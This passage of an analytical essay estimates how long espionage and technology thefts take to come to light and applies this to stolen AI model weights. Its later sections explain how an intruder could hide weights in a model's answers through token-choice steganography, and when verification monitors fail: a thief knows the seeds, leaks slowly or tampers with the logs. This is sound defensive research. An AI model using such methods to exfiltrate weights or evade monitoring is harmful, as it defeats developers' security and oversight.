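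The choice of start date matters most for people who spied for years. Norwood's lag is 20 years if counted from her first access and 16 if counted from her last. Bourdiol's last thefts apparently came after Vetrov's first documents had reached France.

Line X needs its own row because 11 years is the programme's age when Vetrov exposed it, not the lag of any particular theft. If its officers had stolen at a steady rate from 1970 to 1981, the average theft would have been five and a half years old by then. Including the programme in the median would also count some thefts twice, since Bourdiol was one of the agents the dossier exposed. A government can know about a programme long before it finds the agents. For example, Gouzenko revealed in 1945 that the bomb project had leaked, four years before investigators identified Fuchs.

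Thirteen cases are too few for much precision, and they are not a random sample. All are well documented, mostly because evidence came from the thief's side, and Norwood's is famous partly because discovery took so long. Larger collections of cases avoid some of these problems, but they measure something else.

### How long American spies lasted

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, has collected public information on American spies since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 people in PERSEREC's database and grouped them by when they began spying.

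| Began spying | People | Stopped before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Across the three groups, 92 of the 209 spies failed to pass anything or lasted less than a year. The median spy therefore lasted between one and five years, and about 27 percent lasted five years or more.

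These figures show how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time it took to find them. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka, the former NSA employee in Mitrokhin's notes, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence, according to *How Spies Are Caught*, a US government guide for people with security clearances. Lipka's case would look fairly ordinary in a table that listed only how long each person spied.

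The database also covers more than technology theft, including leaks to the press, work as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and people who tried to sell secrets but never found a real buyer. Many of these would-be sellers were young servicemen in the 1980s who wanted money, which is the main reason so many people in the middle group failed.

Herbig called the decline in long spying careers a "heartening finding". Part of the decline is real, since most people who began spying in the 1980s and stayed hidden for 15 or 20 years had time to appear in the database by 2015. The latest group is harder to interpret, because someone who began in 2012 could not have lasted five years by the end of 2015, and a spy who began in 2005 and was still active in 2015 would not be in the data. Some of the fall from 26 to 18 percent would have appeared even if investigators had not become better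 at catching spies.

In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) listed 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying. Excluding those who fled, the authorities caught 23 percent during their first attempt at spying between 1945 and 1977, and 38 percent from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow attributed much of the increase to a 1978 law that created a special court to approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents in secret. The court approved an average of 530 wiretaps a year between 1980 and 1994, whereas attorneys general had approved 177 a year without a warrant in the decade before 1975. The timing fits this explanation, but Taylor and Snow acknowledged that the Carter administration had also decided to prosecute more spies, and that they could not see the classified files needed to test it.

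Their list is based on criminal charges, so it omits anyone the government knew about but could not prosecute, such as Hall. A database of arrests therefore tends to miss some thefts that only secret sources revealed.

### How long intruders stay in a network

For thefts over computer networks, the best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report*, based on investigations during 2025, gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's first entry and detection (the "dwell time"), up from 11 the year before.

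Mandiant's figure of two weeks is much shorter than six years mainly because its cases include a lot of ordinary crime. Ransomware attackers want the victim to notice, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The median for cyber espionage was 122 days. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door hidden on equipment that security software often cannot monitor. Mandiant warned that companies that keep logs for only 90 days may be unable to tell how such an intruder got in.

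In 52 percent of all the investigations, the victim's own staff found the first evidence. An outside organisation told the victim in 34 percent, and the attacker did in the other 14 percent. These figures show how victims learned of intrusions, including those in which nobody took any technology.

| Measure | Starts when | Stops when | Typical figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure lag (the 13 cases above) | The thief first takes something | The victim's government has evidence of it | Median of 5 to 6 years |
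| Length of spying (Herbig) | The spy begins | The spy stops, voluntarily or not | Median between 1 and 5 years |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | An intruder enters a network | Somebody detects the intrusion | Median of 14 days, or 122 for cyber espionage |

An intruder can copy a file in the first hour and then stay for months or leave the same night. If the victim detects the break-in after 122 days but never works out what the intruder copied, the dwell time is 122 days, but the exposure lag for the file has not ended. Mandiant's figures also leave out the intrusions that would have the longest dwell times, because companies that never noticed an intruder had no reason to call Mandiant.

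### Thefts that came out without an insider

Many of the cases in the table depend on codebreakers, defectors and leaked files, but technology theft can also come to light in other ways. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with ciphers, spied for the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years, and his former wife reported him to the FBI, as Taylor and Snow recount.

Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft company Northrop, did not get nearly as far. He was in serious debt, and for $25,000 he offered to sell information about radar techniques he was working on to a man he believed was a KGB officer. The man was an undercover FBI agent, and in May 1985 a court sentenced Cavanagh to life in prison.

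Owners sometimes notice too. According to Schaab, MAN reported Stemmler before the sale of the centrifuge drawings, but the warning did not prevent it. Trade officials caught the dummy company that was trying to obtain an embargoed computer. The part number on the Soviet copy of Intel's chip showed that it had been copied, but not how the engineers had obtained the original.

*How Spies Are Caught* estimates that about half of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage were caught through a defector from the foreign intelligence service or a source inside it. It attributes the rest to routine surveillance, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes, but does not give a share for each or explain how it classified cases with several kinds of evidence. It also leaves out people without clearances, who make up 44 percent of the most recent group in Herbig's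 data.

Surveillance works best against amateurs. Taylor and Snow counted at least 16 people since 1976, about 12 percent of their list, who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. The FBI was monitoring the calls, and in every case its agents met the seller, bought the material and made an arrest. One man threw a package of documents over the embassy wall, and the Soviets called the fire department because they thought it was a bomb.

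Spies recruited by a spy service or another agent were much harder to stop than volunteers. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which summarizes a Defense Security Service database of 148 cases from 1945 to 1998, reports that the authorities caught almost 40 percent of volunteers in the act but only 7 percent of recruits. Overall, they stopped 26 percent of the spies before any damage and 47 percent by the end of the first year. The case numbers in Fischer's tables show that the second figure includes the first. *How Spies Are Caught* gives the same two percentages for a narrower group, cleared Americans arrested in the previous 20 years, but its wording makes it easy to add them and wrongly conclude that 73 percent were stopped within a year.

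None of these collections gives the share of technology thefts that came to light without an insider. The nearest figures are the guide's figure of one half, for secrets of all kinds, and Mandiant's 52 percent, for intrusions of all kinds. They are enough to show that theft can be exposed without an insider. They are also consistent with the narrower claim that evidence from the thief's side matters most once a competent spy has passed something on and neither the seller's behaviour nor the owner's records have given him away.

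### Why the known lags are too short

Five of the people in the table took atomic secrets in the 1940s. Taking the longer figures, their names became public an average of 38 years after their first thefts. In 1990 the public knew about only two of them, Nunn May and Fuchs, whose average was five and a half years, so a historian might have concluded that atomic espionage comes out fairly quickly. The names of Hall, Norwood and Seborer became public only later, after 51, 54 and about 75 years. The 1990 list could not include any lag longer than about 50 years, so it left out all the slow cases.

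Statisticians call this right truncation. A case enters the data only after its final event has happened, so cases with long delays are still missing. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) describes the typical situation, in which researchers learn of a case at the second of two events and work back to the first. Historians of espionage do the same when they learn of a theft and try to date it.

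Right censoring is a related problem that is easier to handle. If a study follows 100 patients and 30 have not yet fallen ill, the researchers know about those 30 and can include them as delays of unknown length. Historians can't do this for undiscovered thefts because they have no list of them.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose thieves committed 100 thefts 30 years ago, and each has the same chance of coming to light in any year, however long it has already stayed hidden. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is 20 years, the share still hidden after *t* years is e^(−*t*/20). After 30 years it is

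e^(−30/20) = e^(−1.5) = 0.223

so about 22 thefts are still hidden and 78 percent have come to light.

The average lag of those 78 follows from the average for all 100. Since the yearly chance never changes, a theft that has stayed hidden for 30 years has, on average, another 20 to go. The hidden thefts will therefore end up with an average lag of 50 years. Calling the average of the known thefts *m*, the two groups together must give 20:

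0.777 × *m* + 0.223 × 50 = 20

*m* = (20 − 11.15) / 0.777 = 11.4

Averaging only the known cases would give a discovery time of 11.4 years, a little over half the true average. The underestimate is larger for more recent thefts.

| Years since the thefts | Share known | Average lag of the known thefts | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 4.6 years | 20 years |
| 30 | 78% | 11.4 years | 20 years |
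| 60 | 95% | 16.9 years | 20 years |

Detection is equally slow in all three rows, yet anyone comparing the known cases would think it had sped up. The same caution applies to the four computer thefts in the first table. The oldest began in 2009, so none could have a lag of more than about 17 years by 2026. A similar theft that began in 2009 or later and took 20 years to come out would not be known until 2029 or later. Better detection may explain the four short lags, but they would look short even without it.

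Epidemiologists have to correct for this while a disease is spreading, because people who fall ill quickly enter the data first. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) estimated how long people infected with COVID-19 took to develop symptoms, using 65 cases known by 20 January 2020. The uncorrected mean was 3.49 days. Allowing for the missing slow cases raised it by about a third, to 4.69 days.

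A similar correction for espionage would be much less reliable. The 20-year mean is an illustration with no data behind it, and assuming a constant yearly chance of discovery is unrealistic. The chance rose when the states keeping the secrets collapsed, which is why Mitrokhin's notes and the East German records reached the West within a few years of each other. In other cases it must fall over time, as witnesses die and companies delete their logs.

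### Thefts that never come to light

In the model so far, every theft is eventually discovered. That is unlikely in practice, because an agent may keep quiet until he dies, and his intelligence service may destroy its files or keep them secret indefinitely.

Suppose instead that there were 200 thefts 30 years ago, and that half of them will never come to light while the other 100 are discovered at the same rate as before. Investigators would again know of 78 thefts, with an average lag of 11.4 years. The individual lags would also follow the same pattern, so the list would look the same as if there had been only 100 thefts and all of them eventually came to light.

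| | Every theft comes out eventually | Half never come out |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts 30 years ago | 100 | 200 |
| Known today | 78 | 78 |
| Average lag of the known thefts | 11.4 years | 11.4 years |
| Still hidden today | 22 | 122 |

The result does not depend on the figure of one half. Call the share that never comes out *q*, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of the remaining thefts that come out within *t* years. Of all the thefts, (1 − *q*) × *F*(10) are known with a lag of ten years or less, and (1 − *q*) × *F*(30) are known altogether. The proportion of known thefts with a lag of ten years or less is

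[(1 − *q*) × *F*(10)] / [(1 − *q*) × *F*(30)] = *F*(10) / *F*(30)

and *q* has disappeared. The same happens for any other number of years, so the known lags cannot reveal *q*, even if there are thousands of them.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, proved more generally that the same observed delays are consistent with every case having a delay short enough to be seen, or with only one in a thousand having one. A researcher can choose a formula for the delays and extend it beyond the data, but the choice of formula then determines the answer. A formula that closely fits the known cases can still be wrong, because a separate group of cases, such as thefts by a spy service that has never had a serious defector, may have much longer delays.

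Researchers faced a similar problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when they wanted to know how long the disease took to develop after a contaminated blood transfusion. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, noted that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, because the data covered only those who had already developed AIDS. Researchers could compare delays only among those patients.

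Doctors can sometimes estimate the share of patients who will never relapse, because they know how many they treated and can keep following the healthy ones. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) explains that this follow-up must continue well past the time when relapses normally occur. Waiting longer does not help in the same way with espionage, because there is no list of all thefts that includes the undiscovered ones.

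The thief's own records can occasionally help show how many thefts went undiscovered. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, at least 3,000 West Germans were secretly working for the Stasi in 1989. West German investigators presumably did not know about most of them, since they were still at work. Many had nothing to do with technology, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many designs were stolen. The Stasi's SIRA database would be a better starting point. A researcher could draw a random sample of its technical entries and check what share of those thefts West German companies or officials had known about before 1998, when the tapes became readable. The Stasi lost control of its records when its state collapsed, and the share could be very different for services that still guard their files.

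## What the record implies for stolen model weights

The thieves in the 13 cases counted above took things like warhead designs, encryption keys and source code, but none took model weights. Engineers had to study or copy many of these before they were useful, which created more records and let more people know about the theft. Stolen weights already work, so fewer people may need to learn where they came from.

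### What each channel would need today

A codebreaker would need a message that mentions the theft and a way to read it. The Venona analysts had both, because Soviet officers reported their work by cable and their cipher centre had duplicated one-time pads. Modern encryption software normally creates fresh keys automatically, so a codebreaker can't count on a similar mistake. They would more likely need a stolen key, a flaw in the software or access to a device used to read the message. They could also store encrypted traffic to read later, but a message from 2026 that became readable in 2040 would come far too late to protect the model.

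Ideally, a source inside the collecting service would work where Vetrov did, in an office with access to requests, deliveries and evaluations. The Soviet system needed such an office because it served many ministries and had to check whether each drawing was genuine. A service that has stolen a model can test it by loading it and asking it questions, so the hackers, their superiors and a small technical team might be the only people who know about the theft.

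Someone in the laboratory that runs the weights could provide better proof without smuggling out terabytes of data. A hash of the file fits on a scrap of paper. If the thief has converted the file, the source could copy out a few hundred consecutive weights instead. Conversion usually changes each number only slightly, so the developer could still compare them with its own.

The source might not realise the model was stolen, since managers could present it as their own work. An engineer might recognise a rival's architecture, or notice that the model gives another company's name when asked who made it. The name is a weak clue, because a model trained on a rival's answers can learn to give that rival's name even if no weights were stolen.

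Banerjee suggested a better test in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he described as hasty. A developer could train its model to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into any model it suspected of being a copy. Banerjee had in mind a thief who publishes the weights or sells access to the model, but he thought a state was unlikely to do either, because it could not match the developer's prices and publishing the weights would hurt it diplomatically. If the thief kept the model hidden, the developer would need a source in the thief's laboratory to type the phrase, and would have to trust that source with it.

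A defector could supply the same facts, but only up to the day he left, and his defection would warn the thief. He might remember the model's name and roughly when it arrived, and the developer would then at least know which records to search.

A leak requires a disloyal employee or an intruder in the thief's network. A list of file names and sizes would be enough to start an investigation, even if the weights didn't leak. Contractors are the most promising place to look, since the files of a company such as i-Soon might mention a stolen model. A public leak leaves the government with little to keep secret, so the developer would probably hear about it immediately.

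### How many people would have to know

The best reason to expect a leak is that AI development involves large teams. Nevo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that no head of a leading laboratory has 50 employees whom he can be at least 98 percent sure would not steal the weights. Even if 50 employees each had only a 2 percent chance of stealing them, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost two-thirds (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). Nevo was warning developers about their own staff, but a thief also has to rely on people, who might reveal the theft.

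| People who know of the theft | Chance of a leak if each is 98% reliable | Chance of a leak if each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 39% |

These reliability figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. It also sets no deadline, so the leak could come decades later. A disclosure helps the developer only if it reaches the developer or its government. Someone in a secret state programme may face a long prison sentence or execution for leaking, so the 99.9 percent column may be closer to the truth for an intelligence service, and the 98 percent column for a commercial laboratory.

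How many people know about a theft depends on what the thief wants. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares weights with the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts consulted for the report thought that attackers at every skill level could feasibly exploit human weaknesses to get it. If a thief also steals know-how, or has many engineers study the stolen model to improve its own, it has the same difficulty keeping its secret.

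A thief who only wants to use the model can copy the developer's precautions and keep the weights in one place. Thousands of officials could use the model through an internal website without learning its origin. Banerjee thought that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one, which would give the thief less reason to show the weights to many engineers. By contrast, Soviet engineers who copied an American chip tester had to take the design apart, and their ministry then reported how much work copying had saved.

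The history is therefore a better guide to a state that shares a stolen model among companies and contractors than to a small intelligence unit that keeps it to itself. Such a unit might never produce the yearly reports and evaluations that made Vetrov's files informative.

### Access to people in China

The public can't know how many suitable sources American intelligence has in China. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) describes a New York Times report that China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 American sources between 2010 and 2012. At least a dozen died, and one was shot in front of colleagues. The Times relied on ten current and former officials, who spoke anonymously.

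Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a traitor inside the CIA, some thought China had broken into the agency's secret communications system, and others suspected careless spying. The investigators focused on a former CIA employee but lacked the evidence to arrest him. By 2013 the FBI and CIA had concluded that China could no longer identify American agents. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its networks.

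The losses show that one failure can remove many sources at once and could leave an agency unable to learn of any theft for several years. The losses are a poor guide to how many sources the agency has in 2026, and nothing suggests that the people China caught knew about stolen technology.

The CIA now uses public videos to recruit sources. One, released in Mandarin in February 2026, follows a fictional Chinese officer who becomes disillusioned with corrupt leaders and contacts the agency. *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* (CBS News) quotes an official as saying that earlier videos had "inspired new sources". The official also said that more people with knowledge of China were volunteering through the agency's dark web site, but the agency gave no figures. The Washington Times (2026) reported that two videos had received 82 million views within 30 days,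 but that nobody outside the agency knew whether they had produced any recruits.

The CIA has an interest in saying the campaign works, since the claim may encourage volunteers and worry Beijing. If the campaign does work, someone like Mitrokhin could now make contact without visiting several embassies. The agency would still have to decide whether each volunteer was genuine, as it did with the man who brought the W-88 document. The February video was also aimed at military officers, who may know nothing about a model running in a civilian laboratory.

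China has made it harder for its AI specialists to travel. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, out of concern that they might reveal secrets or take jobs abroad (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for overseas trips, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

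China had long restricted travel by academics, public employees and executives of state companies. Fortune (2026) noted that extending the limits to startup founders and researchers at private companies was new. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, saw the limits as a sign that Beijing regards technical talent as a strategic asset. The limits are not evidence that these companies have stolen weights, because a developer might also restrict travel to protect its own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list restrictions on researchers' travel among the measures that the highest levels of security might require.

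Whatever the motive, fewer trips abroad mean fewer chances to meet a foreign intelligence officer or to defect. Vetrov made his French contact while posted to Paris, but he supplied all his documents in Moscow, so travel limits cannot rule out another source like him. The limits also don't apply to Russia or any other state that might steal a model.

### How soon a warning could arrive

The lag model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how likely a warning is while the weights are still new. Let *p* be the share of thefts that ever come to light, and let τ be the average lag of those thefts in years. The chance that a theft has come to light within *t* years is

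*p*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

If half of all thefts eventually come to light, after an average of eight years, the chance that a given theft is exposed within six months is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5/8)) = 0.5 × 0.061, or about 3 percent.

| Share ever exposed (*p*) | Average lag (τ) | Within six months | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 years | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 3% | 11% | 36% |
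| 0.9 | 8 years | 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 3 years | 14% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 20% | 43% | 50% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. In this model, an average of eight years gives a median of about five and a half, close to the median of the 13 known cases. Three years is roughly the average for the four thefts of computer files. Both averages may be too short because thefts that haven't been exposed yet are missing from the record. The values for *p* are guesses.

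The chance of an early warning is low even on optimistic assumptions. If every theft eventually came to light, the average lag would still have to be under nine months for the developer to have a 50% chance of a warning within six months. When *t* is much shorter than τ, the formula is close to *p* × *t*/τ, so doubling the share of thefts that come to light helps about as much as halving the average lag.

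The model may still overstate the chance in the first months, because a source has to hear about the theft, find a safe way to report it and convince his handlers. The formula also covers only evidence from the channels in the historical record. A developer that catches the copying on its own network would know much sooner.

### How quickly weights lose their lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into a single index of model capability. On this index, the best open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

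A model holds first place for even less time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

| What happens | Typical time | Chance of exposure by then, with an average lag of 8 or 3 years and *p* = 0.5 |
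|---|---|---|
| Another model takes first place | 7 weeks | 1% or 2% |
| Open-weight models catch up | 4 months | 2% or 5% |
| Chinese models catch up with American ones | 7 months | 4% or 9% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's average gap since 2023, a period in which the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. In all three rows, the weights would very probably have lost their lead before a human source or a leak exposed the theft.

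These times start when a model reaches the top of the index, but a thief may steal weights before the developer releases them. Banerjee thought an unreleased model could be worth stealing if it greatly sped up the thief's own AI research. The weeks or months before release would then add to the thief's advantage. A composite index can also understate the gap in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

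In 2024 Nevo said that stolen weights might advance an attacker by years. That estimate now looks too high for general abilities, because anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model only a few months behind the leaders. It could still hold for an ability that open-weight models lack.

#### Why misuse value can last longer

A model loses commercial value when rivals release better ones, but it remains just as useful for misuse, because that depends on what the model can do. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, Nevo said, he would not much care that its developer had a more capable one a few months later. Making the next version safer would not protect against this either, since the thief would still have the old one.

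A thief can do lasting damage with a stolen model even if open-weight models match it within months, as Epoch's figures suggest they might. Hackers with a model that is six months ahead, for example, could break into networks and keep their access long after everyone else had caught up. The thief's advantage could also last longer if the developers of open-weight models deliberately leave out a dangerous ability.

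A warning that arrives two years after a theft may therefore be useful even if it has no commercial value. The government would know that a foreign state had a model with certain dangerous abilities, and could look for attacks that used those abilities. The developer could search for whoever copied the weights, since that person might still work there and have access to its newest model.

### Detecting a theft without an informant

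A developer can check for one kind of theft itself while it is happening. Inference servers hold a model's weights and produce its answers. An intruder who controls one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. For instance, if the model could plausibly write either "big" or "large", the choice could stand for a 0 or a 1. The developer can't simply block this route, because its business is to send out text.

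Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed repeating a random sample of the model's work on a separate, trusted server. A model gives every possible next token a score. In the method they tested, the server then adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all these random numbers. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same token, as in this invented example:

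| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| "large" | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

An honest server should write "big". If the customer received "large", the trusted server records a mismatch.

Some mismatches have harmless causes. Chips can add numbers in a different order depending on how busy a server is, and rounding then changes the scores very slightly. If the two totals had been 2.901 and 2.900, an uncompromised server could have chosen either word. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely such noise was to produce the token the customer received. In the experiments, noise could have changed which token was chosen in only about 2 percent of cases.

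A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in choices that the trusted server would accept. If the server would accept only one token at a given position, the thief can send nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and eight allow three. Adding up the bits across all positions gives an upper limit on the leak, however the thief encodes the data.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers without being detected. That would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so in their example, a one-terabyte model that could otherwise leak in about a day would take more than 200 days.

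By then, open-weight models would on average have caught up. If the thief accepted a compressed copy half the size, however, the time would fall to just over 100 days, less than Epoch's average lag of four months. The estimate also assumes the thief can use the developer's entire daily traffic, so a thief with only a few servers would need longer.

#### Cost and assumptions

The trusted server does less work than the original one because it can process a finished answer in a single pass, whereas the original had to produce it one token at a time. It also doesn't need to check every message. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one such message. To have the same chance of including at least 100, the developer would have to check 12,460.

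Investigating false alarms could cost more than the computing. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as under 10⁻² (1 percent) in one place and as 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, 500-token answers would produce an average of up to five false alarms each at the higher rate, and one in every 20 answers at the lower rate. A developer would need to know which figure is right before deciding how many alarms its staff could investigate.

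The limit on the leak also depends on several conditions:

- The trusted server runs honest code and does not leak the weights itself.
- The developer keeps a complete log of prompts, answers and seeds that the intruder can't change.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the developer will check.
- The intruder can't choose or influence the seeds.
- No other route out of the server exists, such as a signal hidden in the timing of answers.

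These conditions are hard to meet, because an intruder skilled enough to take over the inference servers may also try to reach the logs and the trusted server. Rinberg and colleagues suggested that different teams could run several isolated trusted servers. Some methods of speeding up a model would also require changes to the check and could leave a thief more room to hide data.

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left each developer to decide how to combine their classifier's results from many tokens, and a follow-up with one author in common showed how much depends on that decision. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested one obvious option, an alarm that went off at the first token the classifier rated dangerous. It went off for almost all honest traffic and missed every simulated thief who did not know the seeds.

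The new method adds up weak evidence across answers. It is designed to have at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that the model, the server software and the mix of prompts stay the same as when the developer set it up. In tests, it raised no false alarms and detected every simulated thief who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seeds and leaked slowly often escaped detection for all 250 answers in a test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues noted that leaking this slowly might make it impractical to steal a whole model, but a thief could still get out a small secret such as a password.

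Verification covers only data that leaves through the model's answers. It would not detect an intruder who took the weights from another server, or an employee who copied them from a backup, as Joshua Schulte did with the CIA's hacking tools.
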